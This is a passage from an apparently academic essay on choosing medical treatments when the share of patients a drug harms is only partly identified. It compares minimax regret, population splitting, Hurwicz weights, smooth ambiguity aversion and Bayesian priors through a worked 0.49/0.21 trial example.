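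With only two grades, the share who benefit is B, which lies between 0.28 and 0.49 in the trial and has a midpoint of 0.385. The agent gives the drug if the loss is less than about 63% of the gain. But this loss applies to patients the drug leaves unchanged as well as those it kills, so it works more like a penalty for treating than like harm aversion.

The threshold C can greatly affect how many people are recommended treatment. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with survey data on 8,319 Americans, where the treatment is having a retirement account through an employer and the outcome is self-reported health. When they raised C from 0.25 to 0.30, the share of people for whom their method recommended an account fell from about 80% to 50%.

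### Treating some patients and not others

Both of these papers consider only policies that make the same decision for everyone with the same characteristics. An agent that can treat some people and not others with the same characteristics can reduce its maximum regret further.

Suppose the agent in the 0.49/0.21 trial gives the drug to a randomly chosen share s of patients. If H is 0, it should have treated everyone, and its regret is 0.28 for each untreated patient, or 0.28(1 − s) on average. If H is 0.21, it should have treated nobody, and its average regret is 0.14s. Increasing s lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the maximum regret is smallest when the two are equal. At s = 2/3, both are about 0.093, compared with a maximum regret of 0.14 if the agent treats everyone.

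The agent treats 600 of 900 patients. If the drug harms nobody, 84 of the 300 untreated patients die who would have lived with treatment. If the drug is as harmful as the trial allows, it saves 294 of the 600 treated patients and kills 126. Each death it causes counts three times at λ = 2, so the result is 294 − 3 × 126 = −84, again a loss of 84.

When the interval leaves the choice open, the general formula for the treated share is

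s = (τ − λL) / (λ(U − L)),

which becomes τ/(λU) when L is zero. The share has a simple interpretation: s is the proportion of the harm interval that lies below the break-even point τ/λ. Here that is 0.14 out of 0.21, or two-thirds.

Manski derived the split for any two treatments. The share who should get the new treatment is its largest possible advantage over the old one, divided by the sum of that advantage and the old treatment's largest possible advantage over the new one. In the trial this is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.14), or two thirds. He compares the split with an investor's diversified portfolio. Treating everyone alike risks giving the whole population the inferior treatment. A split removes that risk, though it guarantees that some people will get the inferior treatment.

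The table shows how the agent's choice in the 0.49/0.21 trial changes with its harm aversion.

| λ | Largest regret if all are treated | Largest regret if none are | Choice without splitting | Share treated with splitting | Largest regret with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.28 | treat | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.28 | treat | 67% | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.28 | withhold | 44% | 0.156 |
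| 10 | 1.82 | 0.28 | withhold | 13% | 0.243 |
| 100 | 20.72 | 0.28 | withhold | 1.3% | 0.276 |

An agent that can't split switches from treating everyone to treating nobody when λ passes 2.67, whereas if it can split, the share of people it treats falls gradually as λ rises and never reaches zero. Splitting doesn't solve the problem of the two identical pills, where τ is zero and the hospital still keeps all its patients on the pill it already uses.

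The split also depends on how the planner values gains in overall welfare. Manski considers a planner who values the logarithm of average welfare, so a given gain matters more when welfare is low. Applied to the trial, his formula for this planner assigns 46% of patients to the drug instead of 67%. He shows that a planner who minimises maximum regret will split whenever the better treatment is unknown, as long as the planner's valuation of welfare is continuous and increasing. Under maximin, changing the valuation in this way does not affect the decision.

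### Splitting when the estimates are noisy

The two-thirds split assumes that the agent knows the ends of the interval exactly. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that it is then the only split that minimizes maximum regret. If the ends are estimated with noise, infinitely many rules can be equally good, and these rules can recommend different policies for the same data.

In a simple version of their main example, a government has an estimate of a policy's effect in another country, with a standard error of 1. It knows that the effect at home is within 2 of the true effect abroad. If the effect abroad is zero, the effect at home could be anything from −2 to 2, and the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative. Every rule has a maximum regret of at least 1, because the best the government can do in this situation is to apply the policy to half the population on average. When the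 effect abroad is far from zero, a good rule has a lower regret than this, so rules can differ there without raising the maximum.

One optimal rule adopts the policy for nobody if the estimate is below −1.88, for everybody if it is above 1.88, and for a linearly increasing share of the population in between. Another increases the share along a smooth S-shaped curve that never reaches 0% or 100%. For an estimate of 2, the first rule covers everyone and the second covers 95% of the population. Any weighted average of the two is also optimal. Adopting the policy for everyone whenever the estimate is positive is not optimal, but its maximum regret is only about 1.05. Such an all-or-nothing rule becomes optimal if the effects at home and abroad can differ by at most about 1.25 standard errors.

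Montiel Olea and colleagues suggest two ways to choose among the optimal rules. One is to pick the rule that splits over the narrowest range of estimates, since officials may dislike applying a policy to only part of a population. They prove that the straight-line rule has the narrowest range within a broad class of symmetric rules. This rule sometimes applies a policy to everyone even though harm remains possible. For example, it does so at an estimate of 1.9, which is consistent with effects at home from −0.1 to 3.9.

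The other is to compare what they call profiled regret, which is the largest regret possible when the quantity that the data can reveal, here the effect abroad, is held fixed. This gives each rule a curve across the possible effects abroad rather than a single worst-case value. In the example, the straight-line rule has lower profiled regret than the smooth rule at every effect abroad except zero, where they tie. By the same measure, ignoring the data and always covering half the population does no better than the optimal rules when the effect abroad is zero and worse everywhere else.

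Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification*, change the minimax regret criterion by squaring the regret before averaging it over the samples that the agent might draw. Ordinary minimax regret averages the regret without squaring it. An all-or-nothing rule can have a low average regret and still produce a large loss whenever sampling error puts the estimate on the wrong side of zero. Squaring penalises rules whose regret varies a lot between samples.

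An agent that uses mean square regret always splits, however precise the data and however narrow the interval. Suppose a trial fully identifies the average effect and the estimate is one standard error above zero. An agent that minimises its maximum mean regret treats everyone, while one that uses mean square regret treats about 92% of people. As the interval widens relative to the standard error, the share treated under mean square regret moves towards one half.

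The choice between these rules hardly matters for the 0.49/0.21 trial, because the trial is large enough that almost all the remaining uncertainty is about H. With λ = 2, the net value of treating at the midpoint of the harm interval is 0.07, with a standard error of about 0.03, and it could be up to 0.21 higher or lower depending on H. If the agent takes the 0.21 as known, although it depends on the estimated survival rate, the straight-line rule, the smooth rule and the mean square rule all give the drug to 66% or 67% of patients.

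### What a split population can reveal

An agent that treats a random part of a population also runs an experiment. Manski proposes that planners learn from such experiments over time, in a procedure he calls adaptive diversification. The planner splits the first group of patients, compares the outcomes of the two parts, recalculates the range of possible effects, and chooses a new split for the next group. Each group gets the split with the smallest maximum regret given what the planner knows at the time, so no patients are given a worse split for the sake of later ones. Manski suggests the procedure for centralised health systems such as the British National Health Service, and he and a co-author have proposed it for tuberculosis clinics in developing countries.

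The procedure works well when the average effect is unknown. Suppose a planner with no harm aversion has only Mueller and Pearl's survey, which places the average effect between −0.42 and 0.58. The planner gives the drug to a random 58% of the first group. If the group is large, the planner sees that 49% of the treated patients survive and only 21% of the others do, and treats everyone from then on.

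A planner with λ = 2 that already has the trial results gives the drug to 600 of its first 900 patients. On average, 294 of them survive, along with 63 of the 300 untreated patients. These averages are the same for every H from 0 to 0.21, because the split only repeats the original trial. The harm interval therefore still runs from 0 to 0.21 after the first group, so the planner treats two-thirds of the next group and of every later one.

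In each group, the planner loses the equivalent of 84 lives if H is at either end of the interval, and never learns which end is closer to the truth. Splitting still protects the planner against the largest mistake, as Manski says it does even when nobody learns anything. But when H is the unknown, there is no reason to expect a temporary split to lead to the right policy.

### How an unused option can change the choice

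Regret compares each option with the best one available, so adding an option can change how the agent ranks the others. Suppose doctors discover a second drug, B, on which 40% of patients survive. They also learn that exactly one of the two drugs is dangerous. Either the original drug, A, harms nobody and B kills 15% of patients who would have lived untreated, or A kills 21% and B harms nobody. The table gives the value of each option at λ = 2, without splitting.

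| Option | Value if A is safe | Value if B is safe | Largest regret without B on the menu | Largest regret with B on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Give neither | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Give B | 0.10 | 0.40 | not available | 0.39 |

The agent gives A when B is unavailable but gives neither drug once B becomes available, even though nothing about A or about going untreated has changed. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A maximin agent never violates this principle, because the worst value of an option doesn't depend on what else is available.

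A defender can reply that B is relevant. If A is the dangerous drug, giving it now means missing the chance to give B, so the mistake carries more regret than before. This accounts for the change in the numbers, but it would be hard to explain to a patient who goes untreated as a result.

A better remedy is to measure regret against a fixed set of options, whatever the agent can choose from. Ben-Michael and colleagues do something like this when they restrict the agent to simple policies. They measure regret against the best policy of any kind, and note that using the best simple policy instead would generally lead to a different choice. With a fixed comparison set, adding an option can't reverse the ranking of two others. Somebody still has to decide what belongs in the set, and that decision can determine who gets treated. Such reversals can't arise when the only options are to act or not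 to act, as in most of the cases considered so far.

### Accepting harm for a large upside

An agent that minimises its maximum regret may accept a large possible harm if the possible benefit is also large. With λ = 2 and no splitting, it gives a drug that raises survival from one-third to two-thirds, although the drug might kill one patient in three. If it did, it would save the other two-thirds, but each death it causes counts three times, so the agent would consider the result much worse than treating nobody.

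Splitting can make this more troubling. The agent with λ = 100 gives 1.3% of patients the drug from the 0.49/0.21 trial. In a population of a million, that is about 13,300 people, and the drug might kill 2,800 of them. Most people who thought harm a hundred times as bad as a missed benefit of the same size would want nobody to get the drug.

The rule can also recommend treatments that nobody knows anything about. Suppose half of patients recover untreated and a new treatment has never been tried, so it might cure everyone or prevent every recovery. At λ = 2, its net value lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so the agent gives it to a quarter of patients.

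One reply is that refusing also has victims, and that N(H) already includes the extra weight on harm, so an agent that then considers only the worst case counts its caution twice. Minimax regret treats both possible mistakes alike, after the agent has given each the weight it thinks appropriate. An agent that finds the risk unacceptable at λ = 2 may have set λ too low.

This is a good answer for the 0.49/0.21 trial but not for the untried treatment, where the agent takes a complete cure seriously without any evidence for it. The agent should leave out states that nobody has reason to believe in, whether good or bad. It could also start with a small trial, which the calculation ignores because it considers each group of patients separately. When the average effect is positive, no finite λ will bring the share treated down to zero, so an agent that wants to rule out certain risks altogether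 also needs a cap.

### Unequal treatment of like patients

A hospital that splits its patients gives the drug to some and withholds it from others who are the same in every respect it can observe. Manski reports that people who readily accept diversification in investment find it controversial in medicine. He answers that a lottery gives each patient the same chance of getting the drug, so it treats them equally beforehand, although unequally afterwards. Whether equal chances are enough is a moral question outside the scope of his mathematics.

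In the 0.49/0.21 trial, treating everyone alike raises the maximum regret from 0.093 to 0.14 at λ = 2. A hospital that considers unequal treatment worse than a loss of 0.047 per patient should therefore give the drug to everyone. At λ = 3, equal treatment means withholding the drug from everyone, and the maximum regret rises from 0.156 to 0.28. The case for a lottery is stronger there because the increase is larger.

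A hospital could hide the lottery by treating patients whose record numbers end in certain digits, but it would still be withholding the drug from some patients for no medical reason. Montiel Olea and colleagues make a related point when they call it unattractive and unnatural for policies to use irrelevant features of the data as a substitute for chance.

### One patient and no second chance

A doctor with only one patient can't give the drug to two-thirds of her patients. If she applies minimax regret without splitting, she prescribes the drug at λ = 2. Manski also gives the individual clinician fewer options than the health planner. In his study of drug doses, where both effectiveness and side effects increase with the dose, a clinician using minimax regret sometimes prescribes a dose that no trial has tested.

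The doctor could instead randomise, prescribing the drug with probability two-thirds. Her expected regret is then the same as the planner's, at most 0.093. But the case for randomising is weaker than the case for splitting. If H is 0, a planner who splits a large population has a regret of 0.093 for certain, while the doctor has a regret of either 0 or 0.28. And if the random draw selects withholding, she needs a reason to abide by it, because withholding has a maximum regret of 0.28 and she could still prescribe the drug, which has a maximum of 0.14.

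Mean square regret, unlike mean regret, distinguishes between splitting a population and letting chance decide for everyone at once. Kitagawa and colleagues discuss a case in which the data give no information about the sign of the effect, so any policy that treats half the population on average minimises the maximum mean regret, even one that treats everybody or nobody depending on random noise. To minimise the maximum mean square regret, the planner has to treat exactly half. If the doctor squares the regret from each outcome of her randomisation before averaging, she should prescribe the drug with probability 0.8 instead of two-thirds.

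Manski's criterion compares the doctor with someone who knows how outcomes are distributed among patients like hers, but not how this patient will respond. This comparison uses everything the trial shows about p1 and p0, and takes the worst case only over H. One might object that regret for a single patient should depend on what that patient needed, not on the share of patients whom the drug harms. At λ = 2, prescribing the drug would then have a regret of 3 if it would kill him, and withholding it would have a regret of 1 if it would save him, so the doctor would withhold it. But this calculation ignores how common each type of patient is, so she would withhold the drug at any positive λ, after any trial that allowed for even one harmed patient in a million.

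## Adjustable caution: Hurwicz weights, smooth ambiguity aversion and priors

At λ = 2, a maximin agent withholds the drug in the 0.49/0.21 trial and a minimax-regret agent gives it. Each rule fixes the agent's level of caution, but other criteria let the agent choose how pessimistic to be about H, separately from the extra weight λ it puts on harm.

### Ellsberg's urn

The usual argument for treating ambiguity differently from ordinary risk comes from a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 120 balls, 40 black and 80 red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, and many would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". Both times they pick the bet with known odds, one in three for black and two in three for red or yellow.

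No single set of probabilities can justify both choices. Someone who prefers black to red because of the odds must think black is more likely. Yellow adds the same probability to both of the other bets, so the second choice implies that red is more likely. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) survey the many experiments and theories that followed and consider ambiguity ubiquitous in the real world.

The drug is like the bet on red because its value depends on H, which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.21. Withholding it is like the bet on black because that is worth 0.21 at every H. Someone who shares Ellsberg's preferences may value the drug less because of its ambiguity, but those preferences don't determine how much less.

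### Weighing the worst case against the best

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best possible values. Let α be the weight on the worst. The drug is worth 0.07 at worst and 0.49 at best, so its score is 0.07α + 0.49(1 − α). This is at least 0.21, the value of withholding, if α is at most 2/3. In general, the agent acts if

τ ≥ λ(αU + (1 − α)L).

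Three of the earlier rules are special cases. Setting α = 1 gives maximin, and α = 1/2 gives the midpoint rule, which is minimax regret without splitting. At α = 0, the agent acts if at least one value of H in the interval would justify acting. With trial data alone, that means acting whenever the average effect isn't negative, however large λ is. Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, notes the match at one half, although his α is the weight on the best case.

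The largest α at which the agent still acts equals the share of patients it would treat under minimax regret if it could treat some and not others, so both shrink as λ grows.

Cui applies these rules to survey data from 3,010 young American men who reported their education and wages in 1976. He uses the presence of a nearby college to bound the effect of education beyond high school on the chance of earning more than the median wage. For one of the men, a fully optimistic rule recommends the extra education, while maximin and minimax regret recommend against it. For anyone whose bounds exclude zero, all the rules give the same recommendation.

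An agent that makes Ellsberg's choices must have an α above one half. At α = 0.6 it would bet on black rather than red and still give the drug, so a moderate dislike of ambiguity doesn't imply withholding the drug.

The match with minimax regret fails when there are more than two options, because the Hurwicz rule scores each option by itself. In the earlier example with a second drug, B, exactly one of A and B is dangerous. At α = 1/2, drug A scores 0.28, B scores 0.25 and giving neither scores 0.21, so the agent gives A. Under minimax regret without splitting, the agent gives neither drug.

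Like maximin, Hurwicz's rule can give a different answer if the agent credits withholding for the harm it avoids instead of penalising the drug for the harm it causes. The drug is then worth 0.49 and withholding is worth between 0.21 and 0.63, so the agent gives the drug if α is at least 1/3. Under this accounting, more pessimism makes the agent more willing to treat, because it doubts that withholding would spare anyone. The two accountings are certain to agree only at α = 1/2, so anyone who sees no real difference between them has a reason to prefer that value.

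### A prior over the unknown harm

A Bayesian agent puts a probability distribution on H and maximises expected value. Because N(H) falls linearly as H rises, only the mean of the distribution matters. The agent acts if the mean is below τ/λ, which is 0.14 in the trial. A uniform prior over the interval has a mean of 0.105, so the agent gives the drug, with an expected net value of 0.28 − 0.21 = 0.07.

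A Hurwicz agent therefore chooses like a Bayesian whose mean is αU + (1 − α)L. But the Hurwicz agent's implied mean depends only on the ends of the interval, while a Bayesian can use other knowledge. In the example of the two identical pills, a Bayesian who knows the chemistry doesn't mind which pill the hospital uses, but a Hurwicz agent refuses to switch at any α above zero.

The result of using a uniform prior depends on which quantity the agent spreads its belief over. A uniform prior over H gives H a mean of 0.105. A doctor might instead think about the number of patients harmed for each patient helped, which lies between 0 and 21/49. A uniform prior over that ratio gives H a mean of about 0.086. Both priors favour the drug at λ = 2. At λ = 3, the drug's expected net value is −0.035 under the prior over H and 0.023 under the prior over the ratio, so two agents who each claim to assume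 nothing would make opposite choices.

In most problems the choice of prior matters less as data come in, but Christensen and colleagues warn that this doesn't happen with a partially identified quantity such as H. The probability of any set of trial results depends only on p1 and p0, so the results don't change the agent's belief about where H lies for any given pair of survival rates.

Two doctors could both accept the survival rates of 49% and 21%, yet one could believe that H averages 0.05 and the other 0.18. The drug's net value would then be 0.18 for the first doctor and −0.08 for the second, and a trial with another million patients would not reduce this difference.

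A Bayesian can answer that the agent may have other evidence even without trial data on how potential outcomes pair up. Doctors may know how the drug damages the body and roughly how many patients are vulnerable to it. That knowledge rarely supports a precise distribution, but the agent only has to judge whether the mean is above or below 0.14, and for many drugs a pharmacologist could do that with some confidence. The prior is a weak basis for the decision when the mean could plausibly be on either side, as it could for a toxic drug with a large average effect.

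### Smooth ambiguity aversion

An agent might accept a prior over H and still trust it less than known odds. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity* (2002, published 2005), Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji describe a manager whose experts disagree about a venture's chance of success. The manager may put a 20% probability on a particular expert being the best informed, but regard that figure as much less solid than a 20% chance in a lottery.

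In their model, the agent first calculates the expected value V(H) of an option at each possible H. It then passes each of these values through an increasing function φ, and finally averages the results using its prior:

score = E[φ(V(H))].

If φ is a straight line, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, so that it flattens out as values rise, a fall in value at an unfavourable H counts for more than an equal rise at a favourable one. The agent then prefers an option whose value is constant across H to one whose value varies with H but has the same average.

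The model represents beliefs with the prior and the attitude to ambiguity separately, with φ. Maximin over a set of priors mixes the two. An agent that uses a wider set than another may know less or may simply be more cautious, and we can't tell which from the set alone.

A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−θx), where a higher θ means more aversion to ambiguity. With this function, adding the same amount to both options changes nothing, so the agent can compare N(H) directly with zero. It gives the drug if the average of exp(−θN(H)) is at most 1. Under a uniform prior, N is spread evenly from −0.14 to 0.28, and the average is

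(exp(0.14θ) − exp(−0.28θ)) / (0.42θ).

This reaches 1 at θ ≈ 11.0. The table shows the certain net value the agent would consider exactly as good as giving the drug.

| θ | Equivalent certain value | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | give |
| 1 | 0.063 | give |
| 5 | 0.035 | give |
| 11 | 0.000 | about indifferent |
| 20 | −0.034 | withhold |
| 100 | −0.103 | withhold |

As θ increases without limit, the value approaches −0.14, the worst case. Klibanoff and colleagues therefore describe maximin as the extreme case of their model, with infinite ambiguity aversion.

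It is hard to say from the formula alone whether θ = 11 is a lot of caution, so consider a simpler choice. An agent thinks a treatment equally likely to have a net value of −0.05 or some positive amount. At θ = 11, it accepts the treatment only if the positive amount is at least 0.12. If the possible loss is above 0.063, it refuses however large the possible gain is. That seems extreme for a treatment with even odds of doing good, so most people who accept the uniform prior should probably give the drug. (The number depends on the units. If the agent counted lives per 100 patients, the same attitude would have a θ of 0.11.)

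The smooth model still needs a prior. A doctor who believes H averages 0.18 withholds the drug at every θ, including zero. Denti and Pomatto (2022) give the model a new axiomatic foundation and study a special case in which the agent believes that data can reveal the true probabilities. A poor prior would eventually stop mattering in that case, but no amount of trial data can reveal H.

### Rules that withhold a verdict

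All these criteria produce an answer even when the evidence is too weak to determine which option is best. Some theorists prefer rules that can leave a choice open. Interval dominance rejects an option only if its best possible value is below the worst possible value of another option. E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi introduced, permits any option that is best under at least one prior the agent considers reasonable.

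If the agent's priors cover the whole interval, both rules permit both options in the 0.49/0.21 trial, because each option is better for some values of H.

The two rules give different results when drug B is also available. Interval dominance permits giving A, giving B or giving neither, because the ranges of their values overlap. E-admissibility rules out giving neither, because at least one of the drugs is always worth more. If q is the probability that A is the safe drug, A is worth 0.07 + 0.42q and B is worth 0.40 − 0.30q. At every q, the better drug is worth more than 0.26, while giving neither is worth 0.21.

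If an agent cannot split patients between the two drugs, maximin and minimax regret both lead it to give neither, which no belief about the drugs could justify. This counts against both rules, though their defenders can reply that the ban on splitting causes the problem. A maximin agent that can split gives A to about 42% of patients and B to the rest, which guarantees a value of 0.26 whichever drug is dangerous.

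An agent must still choose when a rule permits several options. The economist Truman Bewley suggested that it keep to the status quo unless an alternative is better under every prior. If nobody yet receives the drug, this leads to the same choice as maximin, but if doctors already prescribe it, they keep prescribing it. The agent could also use a second criterion, such as Hurwicz's, to choose among the permitted options, but then it still has to choose an α.

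Cui suggests refraining from a decision, or running a randomised experiment, when the bounds on an effect include zero. That is good advice in his setting, where the uncertainty comes from confounding. When only H is unknown, another trial provides no new information, and patients whom the drug could have saved die while they wait.

An agent that chooses arbitrarily can also end up worse off over time. Suppose a hospital is giving the drug and stops, as its rule permits. Later it starts again at a slightly higher price, which the rule also permits because the more expensive drug is still neither better nor worse than no drug. The hospital is now giving the same treatment but has less money. It can prevent this by remembering its earlier choices and refusing any option that is plainly worse than one it has already turned down.

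Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that an agent can choose rationally among options it can't rank. He retells Pascal's wager with many jealous gods. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. Following one faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does and −1 if there is none. A Hurwicz agent with α below 0.9 prefers any one faith to a secular life (Nehring's footnote puts the limit at 0.95, but his payoffs give 0.9).

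If there are more than 20 faiths, however, picking one at random is worse than a secular life whichever god exists, or if none does. The believer has no evidence favouring one god over the others, so the hope that supports his choice would support any other faith equally well. Nehring concludes that he should stay secular. More generally, Nehring thinks that whether an agent can soundly endorse an option depends on what else is available, so a choice that changes with the menu need not be irrational. This partly defends minimax regret against the complaint that it lets an unchosen option change the decision.

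### Changing plans and refusing free information

The most serious objection to ambiguity aversion concerns choices made over time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that anyone who defends Ellsberg's choices as rational must also defend behaviour that most economists would call absurd. They exclude minimax regret and rules that withhold a verdict from their criticism.

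In the urn example, a maximin agent plans to bet on "red or yellow". It then learns that the ball isn't yellow, so it must choose between red and black. The probability of red could now be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of black anything from 1/3 to 1, so the agent switches to black, although it had planned to stay with red in this case. If it had paid a small fee to be able to bet on "red or yellow", it ends up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, when it could have had the same bet for free.

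The same thing can happen with the drug. Suppose researchers establish that it kills exactly ten patients in every 100, all with the same form of a certain gene. Half of patients have form X and half have form Y, the survival rates are the same in both groups, and nobody knows which form is the dangerous one. H is then 0.10 for a patient whose form is unknown. At λ = 2, giving the drug has a net value of 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, so a maximin agent gives it.

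Now a laboratory offers a free test that shows which form each patient has. For a patient with form X, H is either 0 or 0.20, so the net value is either 0.28 or −0.12, and the maximin agent withholds the drug. It also withholds the drug for form Y. The agent knows in advance that either result will make it abandon a treatment it currently favours, so it would even pay to avoid the test.

A Hurwicz agent with α above 0.7 would do the same, as would a smooth agent with θ above about 4.5 that considers the two forms equally suspect. A Bayesian with the same even odds values the drug at 0.08 before and after the test and has no reason to refuse it. A minimax-regret agent also gives the drug whatever the test shows, because its largest regret is 0.12 for giving the drug and 0.28 for withholding it.

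Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these effects are the price of a trade-off that theorists already knew about. An agent can't combine an unrestricted attitude to ambiguity with both of the following:

- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent carries out the plan it thought best at the start.
- **Consequentialism:** the agent ignores what can no longer happen.

In his view, an agent that refuses the test still values information, but values commitment more. If the hospital could bind itself to give the drug whatever the result, the test would do no damage. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reject the comparison with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes. They argue that a smoker can't reason away his craving, but an agent chooses how to model uncertainty and can change its model if it finds the results embarrassing.

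The alternative is to keep the plan and give up consequentialism. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent would then let irrelevant past costs affect its choices. In their example, an agent can pay 3 in advance to receive 10 if the ball is yellow. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the agent bets on red if it paid and on black if it didn't, though it has the same information and the same options in both cases. Siniscalchi shares some of their misgivings and prefers an agent that foresees its own changes of mind and plans around them.

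The objection is weaker for a health planner who evaluates the policy for the whole population. Giving the drug to every patient still kills exactly ten in every 100 after they have all taken the test, so the ambiguity about the two groups cancels out. It remains only if the planner judges each group separately. A doctor treating a single patient has no second group to cancel the ambiguity, so the objection applies fully to her.

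Rules that give no verdict when the priors disagree avoid the reversal. Before the test, giving the drug is better under every prior. Afterwards, neither option is better under every prior, so the rule still permits the agent to carry out its plan but no longer requires it. Nehring counts this as an advantage of representing ambiguity by incomplete preferences. The drawback is that the rule gives the agent no guidance after the test, which is when maximin would have given bad guidance.

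Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest why Ellsberg's choices feel natural. In daily life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have arranged them to his advantage, so it makes sense to be wary. People carry this habit into experiments in which nobody can change the odds. On this account, caution about H would make sense if a manufacturer knew that its drug was dangerous and was hiding the evidence, but less so if the manufacturer has the same trial results as everyone else and can't observe H either.

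### Who may set the weights

At λ = 2, a researcher can recommend the drug by choosing α = 0.6 or oppose it by choosing α = 0.7. Sarvet and Stensrud regard the choice among such rules as another subjective decision for the investigator and note that different rules can keep giving different answers as the sample grows. Fixing α before the trial would at least stop anyone from choosing it to get a preferred result.

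A trial with a positive average effect has L = 0, so the Hurwicz test becomes τ ≥ λαU and depends only on the product of λ and α. An agent with λ = 2 and α = 1 makes the same choices on such trials as one with λ = 4 and α = 1/2, so these choices don't reveal whether an agent cares more about harm or expects more of it. Whoever sets the two numbers should justify them separately, because raising both on the grounds that H is uncertain counts the uncertainty twice.

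Cui proposes asking each person how much weight to put on the best and worst cases, since people may reasonably differ. This suits a competent patient deciding about her own treatment, because she bears the harm and receives the benefit. The method doesn't work for an unconscious patient, or for a regulator whose decision applies to everyone.

Klibanoff and colleagues treat the attitude to ambiguity as a taste, like a dislike of risk. People are entitled to act on their tastes in their own lives, but a doctor's personal attitude to ambiguity is a poor reason to prescribe a drug to someone else or withhold it. When others bear the harm, the person choosing α or θ should be able to defend the choice to them, including those who would die without the drug.

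A prior, by contrast, is a claim about the world. Al-Najjar and Weinstein quote the game theorist Robert Aumann's observation that it makes sense to ask experts for advice about probabilities but not about tastes. A regulator could therefore ask pharmacologists for a prior over H and ask the public how cautious to be. But no later trial could show that the pharmacologists were wrong about H, so the regulator should publish their reasoning and check whether the decision would change under any prior a reasonable expert might hold.

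## Narrowing the interval before deciding

An agent that can't tell whether H lies above or below its break-even point τ/λ can look for evidence or assumptions that narrow the interval, instead of picking a bolder rule. It can stop well before it knows H exactly. In the 0.49/0.21 trial with λ = 2, lowering U from 0.21 to below 0.14 would justify treatment, and raising L from 0 to at least 0.14 would rule it out.

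Critics of harm aversion have sometimes asked for the exact probability of harm, H, when an interval is enough to decide. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn add survey data to the trial and point out that H is still unknown. Watson and Beckers calculate that the same data put H between 0 and 0.12, which is enough for an agent with λ = 2 to treat.

### What people's own choices reveal

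People's treatment choices reflect what they know about themselves. A trial loses this information because it assigns treatment at random, so combining a trial with a survey of people's choices shows more than either can alone.

Watson and Beckers invent a survey to go with the trial. Of every 100 people, 70 choose the drug and 28 of them survive, while 30 avoid it and 14 of them survive. According to the trial, 21 in 100 would survive if nobody took the drug. Of those 21, 14 are avoiders, so the other 7 must be choosers. If everybody took the drug, 49 would survive. Of those 49, 28 are choosers, so the other 21 must be avoiders.

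| Group | Share of population | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Upper bound on harm in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 70% | 40% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Avoiders | 30% | 70% | 47% | 0.30 |

The last column gives U for each group, calculated with the usual formula. The average over the population is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. The improvement on 0.21 comes entirely from the avoiders. Only 30% of avoiders would die on the drug, so it can't kill all of the 47% who would live without it.

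A survey of people's own treatment choices is informative if it separates people whose survival rates differ, even when they choose badly. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) compares the results of doctors' usual decisions with those of giving out the same number of treatments at random. If the usual decisions do better, the doctors are using information about who benefits, whether they know it or not. In Watson and Beckers's survey, 42% survive under their own choices, compared with 40.6% under a lottery. In the data that Dawid and Senn use, only 30% survive under their own choices, which is worse than under a lottery, yet those data narrow the interval further.

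The trial and the survey can be combined only if they describe the same population. Sarvet and Stensrud add that the relation between people's intentions and their outcomes must stay the same until the agent uses the results. A news story about side effects could change who wants the drug, and the old figures for choosers and avoiders would then no longer apply.

A new drug also has no patients who have chosen it yet. Researchers can get around this by asking trial participants, before assigning treatments, which one they would choose. This adds only one question to a trial, but few researchers ask it.

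### Stochastic monotonicity

Instead of collecting more data, the agent can make an assumption about how the drug works. Classical monotonicity is the assumption that the drug kills nobody who would have lived without it. H is then zero, B equals τ, and harm aversion makes no difference to the decision.

This is a very strong assumption if survival depends partly on chance. Watson and Beckers use nondeterministic causal models, in which a patient's outcome can be random even when all its causes are fixed. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) develops the account of counterfactuals behind these models. If a model includes every cause of the outcome, only chance is left, so a given patient's outcome with the drug is independent of their outcome without it. Beckers admits that complete models are hard to find, except for systems that people have built, such as computer programs.

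Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of surviving with the drug and a 50% chance without it. The probability that he would die with it and live without it is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The drug improves his chances, but it has a substantial probability of harming him in the counterfactual sense. Classical monotonicity would require every patient to be certain either to survive with the drug or to die without it.

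Watson and Beckers therefore propose stochastic monotonicity, which requires only that the drug never lowers anyone's chance of survival. A patient who takes the drug may still die when, by chance, they would have survived without it.

| Evidence and assumption | Benefit B | Harm H | Decision at λ = 2 | Largest λ at which treatment is justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial only | [0.28, 0.49] | [0, 0.21] | undecided | 1.33 |
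| Trial and survey | [0.28, 0.44] | [0, 0.16] | undecided | 1.75 |
| Trial, survey and stochastic monotonicity | [0.28, 0.395] | [0, 0.115] | treat | 2.44 |
| Trial, survey and classical monotonicity | 0.28 | 0 | treat | unlimited |

Let b be a group's survival rate with the drug and c its rate without it. Under stochastic monotonicity, the probability of harm in the group is at most c(1 − b)/(c + 1 − b). This bound is 0.086 for the choosers and 0.183 for the avoiders, and averaging the two, weighted by group size, gives the overall bound of 0.115.

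In the worst case for the choosers, 30% survive only if treated, and the other 70% have a one-in-seven chance of surviving with or without the drug. The only people counted as "harmed" are those in the 70% who die on the drug but would have survived by luck without it.

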